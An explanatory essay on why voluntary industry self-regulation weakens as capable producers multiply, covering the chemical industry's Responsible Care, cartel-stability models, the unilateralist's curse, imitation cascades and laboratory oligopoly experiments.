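# How industry self-regulation weakens as the number of capable producers grows

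## What industry self-regulation is and why the number of producers could matter

Industry self-regulation is the practice of companies setting rules for themselves, alone or together, without a legal duty to do so. Video game publishers in the United States put age ratings on their games under such a scheme, and toy makers in Japan test their products against a common safety standard. Other schemes deal with dangers to people other than customers. In 1989 the main trade association of American chemical makers adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, plant safety and emergency planning that every member had to accept. Economists and political scientists have long argued that voluntary rules weaken as more companies become able to make the product. If they are right, the problem is worst for technologies that can hurt many people and get cheaper every year.

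### Where self-regulation ends and law begins

Priest (1998), in *The Privatization of Regulation*, divided regulation into seven jobs: writing the rules, making them known, watching for breaches, acting on them, judging disputes, imposing penalties and reviewing the whole arrangement. A government or a trade association can do all seven, except that only the state can impose criminal penalties. Most schemes divide the work. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a study of 23 consumer schemes, calls this co-regulation when companies share the work with public bodies. Some of the financial schemes in that study are close to law, because a firm must join to get an operating licence.

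*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) defines self-regulation more narrowly, as only what companies do for the public beyond what the law requires. Obeying a legal pollution limit, for example, would not count.

Rules that a government negotiates under threat of law are harder to classify. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, built an economic model of agreements that polluters join because they expect legislation if they refuse. In 2010, for example, the US Federal Communications Commission proposed a rule against surprise mobile phone bills. The carriers' association then revised its code to promise customers free usage alerts, and the commission put its proposal on hold while keeping the right to revive it. No law bound the carriers, but their code is poor evidence of what they would have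 done without the threat of a rule. Priest concluded that self-regulation seems to work best in the "shadow" of government action. If a rule survives in an industry with many producers because a regulator is ready to step in, the regulator deserves much of the credit.

### Why companies bind themselves

Companies in the same industry share a reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, by Barnett and King, measures this effect by tracking chemical companies' share prices after 92 industrial accidents between 1980 and 2000, excluding the company at fault each time. Before December 1984, when a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, an average accident lowered the share price of other companies in the same line of chemicals by about 0.3%. The loss was about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program,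 and negligible afterwards. These effects are small, and accidents explain very little of the movement in share prices. But Barnett and King also checked whether the losses shrank because the public was forgetting Bhopal, and found no sign of it.

The second usual motive is fear of regulation. The chemical association stated this motive openly, arguing that voluntary cuts in pollution would cost less than cuts imposed by government. A further motive is protection from liability. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company facing a damages claim can cite its membership to show that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent. This motive both helps and harms the scheme, because the protection is worth most to companies with a high risk of accidents.

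The last motive for self-regulation is conviction. Lenox expects it to be rare because shareholders tend to remove managers who spend company money to benefit outsiders, and cheaper rivals tend to drive the rest out of business. Lenox allows an exception for privately held firms whose owners will accept a lower return.

### The vocabulary

A capable producer is an organisation able to make the product at the level where the risk arises, whether or not it has joined the rules. A company that runs a reactor full of toxic gas is a capable producer even if it has not joined Responsible Care. Entry cost is the money and time a newcomer needs to become a capable producer. Bulk chemicals require a plant, permits and engineers, while some kinds of software require only one programmer working evenings for a few months.

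Free riding means benefiting from others' restraint without exercising any oneself. Barnett and King found that the calmer stock market that followed Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, helped outsiders as much as members. A company could therefore stay out, save the expense and still gain. Nash describes the same temptation in lobbying, where firms benefit from a trade association's victories even if they pay no dues.

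Defection means breaking a common rule, withdrawing from it or never agreeing to it. From 1985 the American Direct Marketing Association kept a list of people who did not want sales calls. It could discipline only its members, so telemarketers outside the association could still call people on the list. The OECD reports that the government judged the scheme ineffective and replaced it with a binding rule.

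Coverage is the share of producers, or of output, that follows the rule, and the two measures can give very different results. In King and Lenox's data, Responsible Care had about 160 members in 1996 out of roughly 1,500 chemical firms, or about one firm in nine. Those members owned about a third of the plants, and the association as a whole made most of the industry's output by volume.

A gatekeeper is a body that controls producers' access to customers and can shut out those who break the rules. At the medieval Champagne fairs, the traders jointly appointed judges who could expel a merchant for breaking a bargain. Modern trade associations seldom have such power. Antitrust law, as Lenox explains, stops companies from jointly boycotting an outsider, and a member facing punishment can resign.

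### Harm that adds up and weakest-link harm

How much of an industry a rule must cover depends on how the harm arises. Some harm adds up across producers, as when each factory's waste makes a river a little dirtier. In other cases, called weakest-link harm, one careless producer is enough to cause the harm, however careful the others are.

Suppose 100 factories each put one tonne of waste into a river every year, and their industry adopts a voluntary rule against it. If 90 comply, the waste falls by 90%, and most people would call that a success. Now suppose 100 companies sell a chemical that can be used to make a poison, and the voluntary rule is to check who is buying. If one seller turns away a would-be poisoner, the poisoner can try another. The figures below assume that the poisoner tries sellers in random order until one agrees.

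| Companies following the rule, out of 100 | Waste still entering the river | Sellers the poisoner must approach, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 tonnes | 1 |
| 50 | 50 tonnes | 2 |
| 90 | 10 tonnes | 9 |
| 99 | 1 tonne | about 50 |
| 100 | none | no seller agrees |

In the river example, each company that joins does the same amount of good, but in the poison market nearly all the good comes from the last few to join. At 90% coverage, a poisoner needs about nine enquiries to find a willing seller, which could be done by email in a morning. Whether 90% coverage is a failure depends on how easily a refused buyer can try again. If every refusal led to a call to the police, nine poisoners in ten would come to police attention on their first attempt, and the rule would be very useful. The OECD says that when a consumer scheme addresses serious risks to health and safety, compliance may have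 to be very high before anyone can call the scheme a success.

Even if the share of producers that follow a rule stays the same, the rule protects far less as the number of producers grows. Suppose 90% of producers follow the rule, and each one that doesn't has a 20% chance of causing a disaster within ten years, independently of the others. With ten producers, one doesn't follow the rule, and the chance of a disaster is 20%. With a hundred producers, ten don't follow it, and the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

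The economic theory behind this contrast goes back to Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), which compared public goods that equal the sum of everyone's contributions with weakest-link goods, which equal the smallest contribution. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer argued that free riding should be lowest in weakest-link situations, and their experiments supported this. If a city wall is only as good as its lowest stretch, for example, a builder who skimps exposes his own house. But this incentive depends on the builder living inside the wall, and a producer may lose nothing if its customers poison people in another country.

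### The claim and its rivals

The claim that voluntary rules weaken as the number of capable producers grows can mean that a smaller share of producers follows the rules, that those who follow them do so less strictly, or that the same coverage protects less, as in the disaster example. The third is arithmetic, but the first two are claims about how companies behave and need evidence.

There are decent reasons to expect self-regulation to weaken as the number of capable producers grows. A company that is one of five has a large stake in the industry's reputation and can see roughly what the other four are doing, while one of five hundred can reasonably assume that its own conduct won't affect whether a new law is passed. A small newcomer with few assets also has less to fear from a lawsuit than an old company with many. The OECD says that having few players makes it easier to agree on rules,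 enforce them and spot cheats, and Priest lists "relatively few industry players" first among favourable conditions. Neither measured the effect. Priest worked from the literature and existing schemes, and the OECD's list of success factors draws on earlier work by consumer agencies.

Both draw on the economist Mancur Olson, whose 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action* started a debate that is still unresolved. *The paradox of group size* (2010) quotes the political scientist Russell Hardin's summary of Olson's thesis: "large groups will fail [to provide collective goods]; small groups may succeed". The standard reply is Elinor Ostrom's studies of fisheries, forests and water supplies. Ostrom found that users of a shared resource could govern it themselves when they were able to negotiate, monitor one another and enforce their agreements. On that view, growth weakens self-governance by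 making these things harder, and a group that keeps them easy can grow without that harm.

Olson's theory also allows for a company with so much more at stake than its rivals that it may bear the cost of restraint alone and tolerate free riders. Lenox thinks that Dow and DuPont did something like this for Responsible Care, and that the programme would probably have collapsed without its leading firms. So a raw count of producers can mislead, at least for harm that adds up across firms. Large firms' restraint helps less with weakest-link harm, because any small but capable producer can still cause it.

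The bigger difficulty is that the number of producers hardly ever changes by itself. Usually entry cost falls, and several things happen at once.

More producers could weaken self-regulation by lowering profits. Competition pushes prices down, and a company with thin margins may cut its safety spending even if it has only one rival. If low profits are the true cause, an industry with many profitable producers should keep its rules, and a price war between two companies should be enough to make them abandon theirs.

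As the number of producers grows, production spreads to more countries. The threat of regulation keeps domestic firms in line, but a foreign producer beyond the government's reach may have no reason to care about it. Ten producers in ten countries could therefore be harder to keep to an agreement than fifty in one country.

Motives become more varied as the number of producers grows. The early companies may resemble one another in size, customers and outlook, while later arrivals include start-ups, hobbyists and state-backed firms. In the weakest-link model in Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, adding identical participants does not affect reliability. Reliability falls with numbers only when participants' costs differ, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom care is very expensive. Field research has not separated the effect of group size from that of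 differences among members. According to SESMAD, a database of studies on shared natural resources, these differences tend to grow with the size of the group, and researchers do not agree on the effect of each.

A new law can make a voluntary rule mandatory, so the voluntary rule ends without having failed. American toy makers wrote a safety standard in 1976, and according to the OECD it became mandatory in 2012. Anyone counting only voluntary schemes would record that as a loss. A law can also rescue a weak scheme, or remove the threat that had kept a strong one going.

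Outside pressure and inspection can also become stronger or weaker. The Tuck School of Business article *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* credits effective programmes to pressure from campaigners or governments and to impartial checks on compliance, often by third parties. Priest's list adds high costs of leaving the industry, a history of cooperation and the ability to punish breaches. If self-regulation works in an industry of six companies that has all of these features, that is weak evidence that it works because there are only six.

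### What different kinds of evidence can show

A mathematical model can show that the claim follows from stated assumptions about profit and punishment, but not that real companies fit those assumptions. A laboratory experiment can change only the number of players, which never happens in a real industry, but the players are volunteers with small sums at stake. Industry statistics cover real companies, but companies choose whether to join a scheme, so members and outsiders may already differ before the rule has any effect. Barnett and King also warn against "bad functionalism", which means guessing what problem an institution solved instead of measuring conditions before and after it appeared. Histories of single technologies give the order of events and the reasons people offered at the time, but several causes usually change together. Collections of case studies tend to overrepresent schemes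 that survived, and the OECD's 23 cases exclude those that largely failed. A company's published pledge is evidence of what it promised, but not necessarily of what it did.

Encryption is a separate case because the United States government restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, rather than leaving American companies to limit them voluntarily. The episode can illustrate how foreign suppliers undermine one country's restrictions, but it isn't evidence of whether companies would have kept an agreement among themselves.

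## Models of how agreements weaken as producers multiply

Economists worked out much of the relevant theory for price cartels, in which companies agree to charge more than they would if they competed. Each company in a cartel gains most if it breaks the agreement while the others keep it. The same is true of companies that agree to a safety rule, even though the rule protects people and a cartel hurts customers.

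### Repeated competition

Suppose n identical companies sell the same product at the same high price and together earn a profit of π a year, so each earns π/n. A company that cuts its price slightly takes every customer and earns all of π for one year. Its rivals then cut their prices too, the price falls to cost, and no company makes a profit again.

Whether cheating pays depends on how much a company values later years. Economists describe this with a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of £1 of profit due next year. Keeping the agreement is worth π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …), and cheating is worth π. The sum in brackets equals 1/(1 − δ), so keeping the agreement pays if

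π/n × 1/(1 − δ) ≥ π, which rearranges to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, the least weight a company must give to future profit for the agreement to pay. It is 0.5 for two companies, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), explains that it rises because each extra company shrinks every member's share of the agreed profit, leaving each with more customers to win by cheating and less to lose if the agreement collapses. The formula also implies a maximum annual interest rate at which companies can keep their agreement, which is 100% for two companies, 25% for five and about 11% for ten.

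The same calculation applies to a safety rule if the rule benefits the companies that follow it. Say five companies each gain £20 million a year because their rule keeps regulators away. One of them could make £100 million by skipping the rule for a year, but then regulators would step in and all five would lose their yearly gains. At a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the rule is worth £200 million to each company, which is more than the £100 million from cheating, so the rule holds. At 0.7, keeping it is worth only £67 million, so the company cheats.

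In many industries a cheater can't take the whole market overnight, because it would first have to build more capacity. Economists represent this with quantity competition, in which companies choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a chapter of lecture notes on implicit cartels, gives the three profits that matter when the price falls in a straight line. Leaving out a factor common to all of them, they are:

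- 1/(4n) a year for a company that keeps the agreement
- (n + 1)²/(16n²) for a single year of cheating
- 1/(n + 1)² a year for everyone after the agreement breaks down.

The critical discount factor is the one-year gain from cheating divided by the difference between the profit from cheating and the profit after the agreement breaks down. This simplifies to (n + 1)²/((n + 1)² + 4n).

| Companies | Critical discount factor, price competition | Critical discount factor, quantity competition |
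|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 34 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The two columns start close together and then separate, for two reasons. The first is that the gain from cheating grows faster under price competition, where a cheater multiplies its profit by n, so by two with two companies and by ten with ten. Under quantity competition, it multiplies its profit by only 1.125 with two companies and by about three with ten. The second reason is that adding companies makes the punishment harsher only under quantity competition, which offsets part of the extra temptation. When an agreement on quantities breaks down, two companies still earn 89% of what they earned before, while ten earn only 33%. A price war wipes out all profit however many companies take part.

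Companies can also punish a company that breaks the agreement more severely than by returning to ordinary competition. In one scheme in the MIT notes, they flood the market until the price is zero and then restore the cartel. If production costs are small, this lowers the critical discount factor to about 0.11 for two companies and 0.67 for ten, but the factor still rises with the number of companies.

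Ivaldi and colleagues also show that the number of companies can be a poor guide on its own. In a market of two companies, one with a 10% share needs a discount factor of 0.9, the same as each company in a market of ten equal companies. They add that very unequal shares usually reflect underlying differences in cost or quality, and that a low-cost company is harder to discipline because a price war would hurt it less.

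Cheap entry could weaken an agreement even before anyone has entered. Suppose a newcomer has a probability µ each year of entering a two-company market and wiping out that year's profit. The critical discount factor becomes 1/(2 − µ). If µ is 50%, that is 0.67, the same as with a third permanent member. The prospect of innovation can have a similar effect. If there is a probability ρ each year that someone invents a product that drives the existing companies out, the critical discount factor is 1/(2(1 − ρ)). It is 0.63 when ρ is 20%, and no agreement can last once ρ reaches 50%.

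Slow detection also weakens agreements. If five companies compete on price and have a discount factor of 0.9, an agreement just holds when rivals take two years to notice and respond to cheating, but fails when they take three. Slow detection matters more for safety rules than for cartels, because a rival's prices are usually easier to see than its safety tests.

The model has two weaknesses as a guide to safety rules. First, as Ivaldi and colleagues point out, theory helps predict when an agreement can last but is little help in predicting whether companies will settle on one, which is a question for experiments with human players. Second, the obvious way to punish a careless company in a safety agreement is for all the others to become careless too, which may hurt them and the public more than the culprit.

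### Coalitions and free riders

In the repeated model, every company starts inside the agreement, but getting companies to join can be as hard as keeping them in. To illustrate Olson's argument about group size, suppose a safety laboratory costs £100 million and brings an industry £300 million in benefits, split equally among its companies. If there are two companies, each gains £150 million, and either would pay for the laboratory alone. Olson called such a group "privileged". If there are ten, each gains £30 million and none would pay alone, although all ten would profit by sharing the bill. Members of a moderately sized group can notice who isn't paying and put pressure on them, but in a very large group nobody notices.

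The example depends on the companies splitting a fixed benefit. If the laboratory were worth £150 million to each company however many there were, any one of them would still be willing to pay for it alone, even in an industry of a thousand. Adding companies would then do harm only because each might wait for another to pay.

Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, find conditions under which larger groups do better. They model groups that lobby against each other for a prize. If the cost of effort rises at least as steeply as its square, the larger group is more effective, even when its members must divide the prize, because spreading the same effort over more members lowers its total cost. If cost equals the square of effort, ten units cost a single company 100, while ten companies doing one unit each bear a total cost of 10. This is a good reason to expect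 large industries to manage some joint projects, such as lobbying or research. It applies less to restraint, because one company's care can't substitute for another's.

Selten (1973), in *A simple model of imperfect competition*, tested whether binding contracts would solve the problem. In the model, each company first decides whether to join cartel talks, without knowing what the others will do. Those that join can agree on limits to their output, and no one can break an agreed limit. Every company then chooses how much to produce. A company can escape a limit only by staying away from the talks.

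Selten chose units in which the largest profit the whole industry can make is 1/4. If all n companies join the agreement, each earns 1/(4n). If one stays out, the others limit their joint output to 1/2. The outsider does best by producing 1/4, which leaves the price 1/4 above cost, so it earns 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. With four companies, each member also earns 1/16 when all join, so none gains by leaving. With five, each member earns 1/20, so every company would rather be the outsider.

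In the full solution, a cartel is certain to form if there are two, three or four companies. The probability falls to 22% with five companies, about 1% with six, and below 0.01% with ten or more. The paper's subtitle, "where 4 are few and 6 are many", refers to this drop. Even with five companies, most of the cartels that form leave one company outside.

The drop is so sharp partly because Selten required identical companies to behave identically. Without that requirement, the model also has stable outcomes in which some companies join and others don't. In an industry of ten, six would join and four would stay out, and the four would earn more than the six. Such a rule would do a lot of good if harm adds up across producers, but very little against weakest-link harm. Selten also expected the dividing line to move with costs and demand, so it may not fall at five in real industries.

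In *A Theory of International Co-operation* (1998), Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, proved a version of Olson's claim. He showed that when no outside body enforces an agreement, only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation. That number depends on the problem, and can be anywhere from fewer than three to 200 or more.

A simple example shows how both can be true. Ten companies each decide whether to exercise restraint. Restraint costs a company 1 and gives every company, including itself, a benefit of b. Companies that sign an agreement do whatever is best for the signatories as a group.

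If b is 0.4, two signatories would each gain only 0.8 from their joint restraint, less than its cost, so they wouldn't restrain themselves. Three would each gain 1.2, enough to make restraint worthwhile. None of the three would want to leave, because the other two would then stop. But a fourth signatory would do better to leave, since the remaining three would continue. The agreement therefore includes only three companies and produces a total gain of 9, compared with 30 under full cooperation.

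If b is 0.11, even nine signatories would gain only 0.99 each, so all ten are needed and all ten stay. The agreement covers the whole industry, but the total gain is only 1. More producers therefore stay in the agreement when cooperation would achieve less.

In the same example, if b stays at 0.4, three companies sign whether the industry has 10, 20 or 100 members, so coverage falls from 30% of producers to 15% and then 3%. With 20 companies, the three signatories produce a gain of 21 out of a possible 140. Barrett (1994) similarly found, in two different models, that environmental treaties nobody can enforce achieve little when many countries share the resource.

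When the game is repeated, signatories can punish cheats, but only if their threats are believable. An account published by FAO, the United Nations food agency, sets out two conditions for such a treaty. Cheating must not benefit any country, and after a country has cheated, the others must have no reason to renegotiate. The second condition is hard to meet in a large group. If one of 50 careful companies becomes careless, the other 49 could threaten to become careless too. But carrying out the threat would destroy nearly all the benefit of the agreement, so the culprit knows the others would probably forgive it.

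### One defector is enough

A model can also leave out motives entirely. Suppose each of n producers has a probability p of defecting in a given year, independently of the others. The probability that all of them keep to the rule is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one defects is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Producers | Chance of at least one defection if p = 1% | Chance of at least one defection if p = 5% |
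|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 14 | 13% | 51% |
| 69 | 50% | 97% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

If each producer independently has a 5% chance of defecting, the chance that at least one defects passes one half with the 14th producer. If each has a 1% chance, it passes one half with the 69th. The number of producers needed to reach that point is roughly 0.7 divided by each producer's chance of defecting, so an industry that halves its members' risk of defecting can have about twice as many members for the same overall risk.

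Producers differ in how likely they are to defect, so an average risk can mislead. The kind of company that enters can matter more than the number that enter. If ten careful companies each have a 1% risk of defecting, the chance of at least one defection is 10%. Adding ten more like them raises it to 18%, but adding a single reckless company with a 20% risk raises it to 28%.

Companies also respond to the same events, so their choices are correlated. Take 14 producers, each with an average 5% risk of defecting in a given year. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody defects, and that in the tenth a price war gives every producer a 50% chance of defecting. The average risk for each producer is still 5%, but the chance that at least one defects in a given year is about 10%, compared with 51% if their choices were independent. Adding more producers would hardly change that 10%, but in the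 bad year about seven of the 14 defect at once. Correlation therefore makes the industry safer if one defector is enough to cause a disaster. If harm instead grows in proportion to the number of defectors, the long-run total is the same but concentrated in the bad years.

Even careful, well-intentioned actors can defect. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of actors who all want what is best for everyone. Any of them can carry out a project alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each one estimates the project's value to the world and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Their errors are independent, and each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Even so, harmful projects go ahead too often, because one overly optimistic actor is enough.

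If the project's true value is V\*, which is negative, and F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, a single actor wrongly goes ahead with probability 1 − F(−V\*). For N actors, the probability that at least one does is 1 − F(−V\*)ᴺ. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The probability that the project goes ahead is then 16% with one actor, about 50% with four and 82% with ten.

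One of the paper's historical cases is the arrival of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, reportedly expecting that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Another case is the design of the hydrogen bomb, which only four governments were thought to know until the late 1970s. Then staff at the American magazine *The Progressive*, who believed that nuclear secrecy was itself dangerous, pieced the design together and published it.

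If an industry can adopt a safety rule only by unanimous agreement, one company that wrongly thinks the rule is harmful can block it. A larger industry is more likely to contain such a company.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that actors in this position defer to the group, for example by voting or following existing laws and customs. A large group of American microbiologists did something close to this in 1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its risks. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

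Bostrom and colleagues also discuss the objection that a fully rational actor would correct for the problem without any vote. Sensible bidders at an auction know that the winner is often whoever overestimated the prize, so they bid less than their estimate. Similarly, an actor who knows that others could also go ahead should demand stronger evidence. In one version of the model, where projects are as likely to be good as bad, a single actor should act on any positive estimate. Two actors should each wait for an estimate above 0.54, and four should each wait for one above 1.

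Suppose 15 laboratories can each publish a method that is equally likely to be helpful or harmful, and that wrongly publishing is as bad as wrongly staying silent. Each has private evidence that points the right way 75% of the time. If every laboratory with favourable evidence publishes, a harmful method has a 99% chance of being published by at least one of them.

A more careful laboratory would notice that its choice matters only if the other 14 stay silent. If they are silent because their evidence was unfavourable, it should stay silent too. But if every laboratory reasoned this way, all would stay silent whatever their evidence, so a laboratory with favourable evidence could infer nothing from the others' silence and should publish. In equilibrium, a laboratory with favourable evidence publishes about 15% of the time. A harmful method is then published about 43% of the time, and adding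 any number of laboratories barely changes that figure. A majority vote among the 15 would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

Actors can escape the curse without communicating, but this takes difficult reasoning that Bostrom and colleagues doubt people can usually manage. The correction works for actors who don't care who carries out the project. A company that wants to be first to market does care, so it has a reason to go ahead even when it suspects that its own estimate is too optimistic.

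A more basic objection is that acting alone has often done good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, gives the examples of Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends and the threat of prison, and that a general rule of deference would slow progress. The essay accepts the need for caution with weapons technology, but holds that people already understand its dangers and that well-meaning individuals cause few of the problems.

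In an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admitted that the principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they called embarrassing. They offered two possible replies. Perhaps the curse helped in the past because it counteracted excessive deference, in which case removing it is wise only if people have become less deferential. Or perhaps humanity was lucky, because the benefits of science and invention may depend on one another so closely that centuries of bold decisions amount to a single gamble that succeeded.

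Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. On this view, the curse matters most where no such checks exist, as with new technologies, poorly regulated industries and rare catastrophes. This seems the right way to settle much of the dispute, since it separates Galileo's claims, which critics could examine and reject, from Austin's rabbits, which nobody could recall. Voluntary safety rules tend to matter most in cases like the rabbits, where a mistake is hard to reverse and no later check will catch it.

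### Cascades

The models so far leave out imitation. A company may follow a safety rule willingly but give it up once enough of its rivals have, either because it fears losing business to them or because it concludes that the rule no longer counts. Some AI companies have competitor clauses that let them lower their safeguards if a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones. The sociologist Mark Granovetter popularized models of this kind of imitation in the late 1970s, using the example of people deciding whether to join a riot.

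Each company in the model has a tolerance, which is the number of rivals that must relax their standards before it does too. If r companies have relaxed so far, the next count is the number of companies with a tolerance of r or less. The process stops when the count no longer changes.

A company's tolerance is the number of other companies that must relax the rule before it does too. If ten companies have tolerances of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the company with tolerance 0 relaxes the rule on its own, and the company with tolerance 1 follows. Those two are enough for the next company, and the process continues until all ten have relaxed the rule, including one that would have kept it if only eight others had relaxed it. If a single tolerance is raised from 1 to 2, the first company still relaxes the rule, but no company has a tolerance of 1, so the other nine keep it. If the change is from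 5 to 6 instead, the process stops after five companies.

The two industries start out almost identical, with average tolerances of 4.5 and 4.6 and nine of the ten companies the same, yet one loses its rule completely and the other keeps 90% coverage. A survey of companies' commitment would be nearly useless for predicting which industry loses its rule. If companies return to the rule as readily as they left it, a regulator could restore it by forcing only the company with tolerance 0 to comply. The company with tolerance 9 would then return, followed by the one with tolerance 8, and so on until all ten comply.

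A new company can restart defections that had stopped. Suppose an eleventh company, which never adopts the rule, joins the industry in which one company has relaxed and nine hold firm. Two companies are now outside the rule, which is enough for the two with tolerance 2 to abandon it. With four companies outside, the rest abandon it too.

More producers can also protect against a cascade if companies respond to the share of rivals that have relaxed their standards instead of the number. Suppose every company relaxes once 10% of its rivals have, and each also has an independent 5% chance of relaxing on its own. With 11 companies, one defector makes up 10% of every other company's rivals, so the chance of a general collapse is 43%. With 101 companies, a collapse takes ten defectors, and the chance of at least that many is about 3%. The larger number of companies helps when harm adds up across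 them, but it helps little when one defector can cause the harm alone, since the chance of at least one among 101 is over 99%.

### Incentives, error and imitation

The models attribute the weakening of agreements to different causes, and each cause should have distinct observable effects in a real industry. In the repeated-game and coalition models, the cause is incentives. If these models are right, a rule should weaken when profits shrink or detection slows, even if no new producer arrives, and recover if breaking it becomes expensive.

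Agreements weaken in the one-defector model because many producers decide separately, and in the unilateralist's curse because producers make honest, independent errors. In either case, defections should be scattered through time, with little connection to what rivals have just done. Sharing evidence should reduce honest errors, but it would not stop a company that already knows its conduct is harmful.

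In a cascade, companies defect because they imitate others that already have. Defections should therefore cluster soon after the first, and later defectors should cite their rivals when they explain their decisions.

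## Laboratory experiments on the number of firms

In a laboratory market, researchers can change the number of firms without changing the other rules. Volunteers, usually students, sit at separate computers, and each plays a firm. In the most common version, each participant chooses how much to produce, the computer sets a price that falls as total output rises, and participants then see their profits. The same group usually plays 20 rounds or more, and the researchers pay participants according to their profits.

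Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, used a market in which the price was 100 minus total output and each unit cost 1 to make. Two firms earn the most together if each produces about 25, for a profit of 1,225 each. But either firm can earn about 1,378 by producing 37 while the other stays at 25. This incentive to produce more disappears only when each firm produces 33 and earns 1,089. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither firm can gain by changing its own output alone, and it is the prediction for firms that don't cooperate. Output below the prediction indicates restraint, while output above it indicates stronger competition than predicted.

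Restricting output can stand in for paying for safety, because it lowers a firm's own profit and raises its rivals' profits. The comparison is imperfect because much of the benefit of a safety rule goes to outsiders, and breaches are harder to spot than in the laboratory, where participants see total output or their rivals' choices after every round. The effects of output also add up across firms, so one firm that overproduces reduces its rivals' profits only a little. Experiments in which firms set prices are closer to weakest-link harm, because customers buy from the cheapest seller and a single low price can take all the other firms' profits.

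### Where cooperation stops

*Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) compared markets of two, three, four and five firms under the same rules. Participants played for 25 rounds, with six to eight markets of each size. Averages in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries* (Horstmann, 2016) imply that output was about 90% of the predicted level with two firms, 99% with three, 98% with four and 104% with five. Only some of the two-firm markets colluded. The paper's title responds to Selten, whose model put the dividing line between four firms and six. Cooperation probably stopped at a smaller number in the experiment because participants could not talk to each other, while Selten's firms could sign binding contracts.

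Perhaps 25 rounds are too few for people to learn to cooperate. In an earlier experiment of 1,200 rounds, markets of two and three firms had slowly moved towards collusion. Oechssler and colleagues repeated it with six two-firm markets and six four-firm markets, giving participants four seconds a round. Participants did not know the profit formula but could see what each rival had produced and earned. In the first 50 rounds, output was 13% above the prediction with two firms and 47% above it with four. In the last 400 rounds, it was 11% below the prediction with two firms but still 12% above it with four. Three of the two-firm markets kept to the most profitable joint output. No four-firm market did, although one came close around round 800 before drifting back.

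The evidence is less clear on whether three firms collude more than four. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined earlier experiments with two of their own, which had 368 participants. They found that collusion fell from two firms to three and again from three to four. An earlier version of the work, in Horstmann's 2016 dissertation, found no reliable difference between three and four.

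Whether collusion clearly falls when a market goes from three firms to four depends partly on the scale used. On one scale in the dissertation, 0 is the price theory predicts without collusion and 1 is full collusion. In an experiment with identical firms, those competing on price scored 0.83 in markets of two, 0.61 in markets of three and 0.43 in markets of four. Those competing on quantity scored 0.63, 0.40 and 0.28. With about a dozen markets of each kind, chance could explain the drop from three to four. The drop is statistically clear on a scale where 0 is the zero-profit price, but that scale also includes the fall in price that theory predicts when a firm is added, even if firms cooperate no less.

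Horstmann's four-firm markets also came much closer to full collusion than those of Huck and colleagues, which score only about 0.07 on the first scale. Participants in Horstmann's experiment played for 60 rounds and saw every rival's price, output and profit. In a related experiment, letting participants change their decisions at any moment, instead of in rounds, lowered the profit-based collusion score by about 0.20, while adding a third firm lowered it by 0.22. The estimate for timing is imprecise, but it suggests that the number of firms at which cooperation stops depends heavily on how the market works.

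### What talking changes

Participants in these experiments had to cooperate without communicating, whereas companies that write a safety rule can discuss it. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, measured how much discussion helps. In their experiment, 168 students acted as firms and set prices from 0 to 100 for identical products that cost nothing to make. The firm with the lowest price served all the customers. Most groups first played without talking, then played again with a minute of typed chat before each round. Promises made in the chat were not binding.

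| Firms in the market | Average selling price without chat | Average selling price with chat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Chat raised the price and total profit in all 24 of these markets. Eight firms that could talk did about as well as two that couldn't. The gain from chat was about 43 with two firms, 75 with four, 62 with six and 54 with eight. Two firms gained less than four because they already did fairly well without chat, while larger groups found agreements harder to keep even with it. The evidence for a peak at four is thin, since there were only six markets of each size and even the difference between two firms and four had borderline statistical significance. But if companies start cartels where they gain most from talking, the smallest industries would not necessarily have the most cartels.

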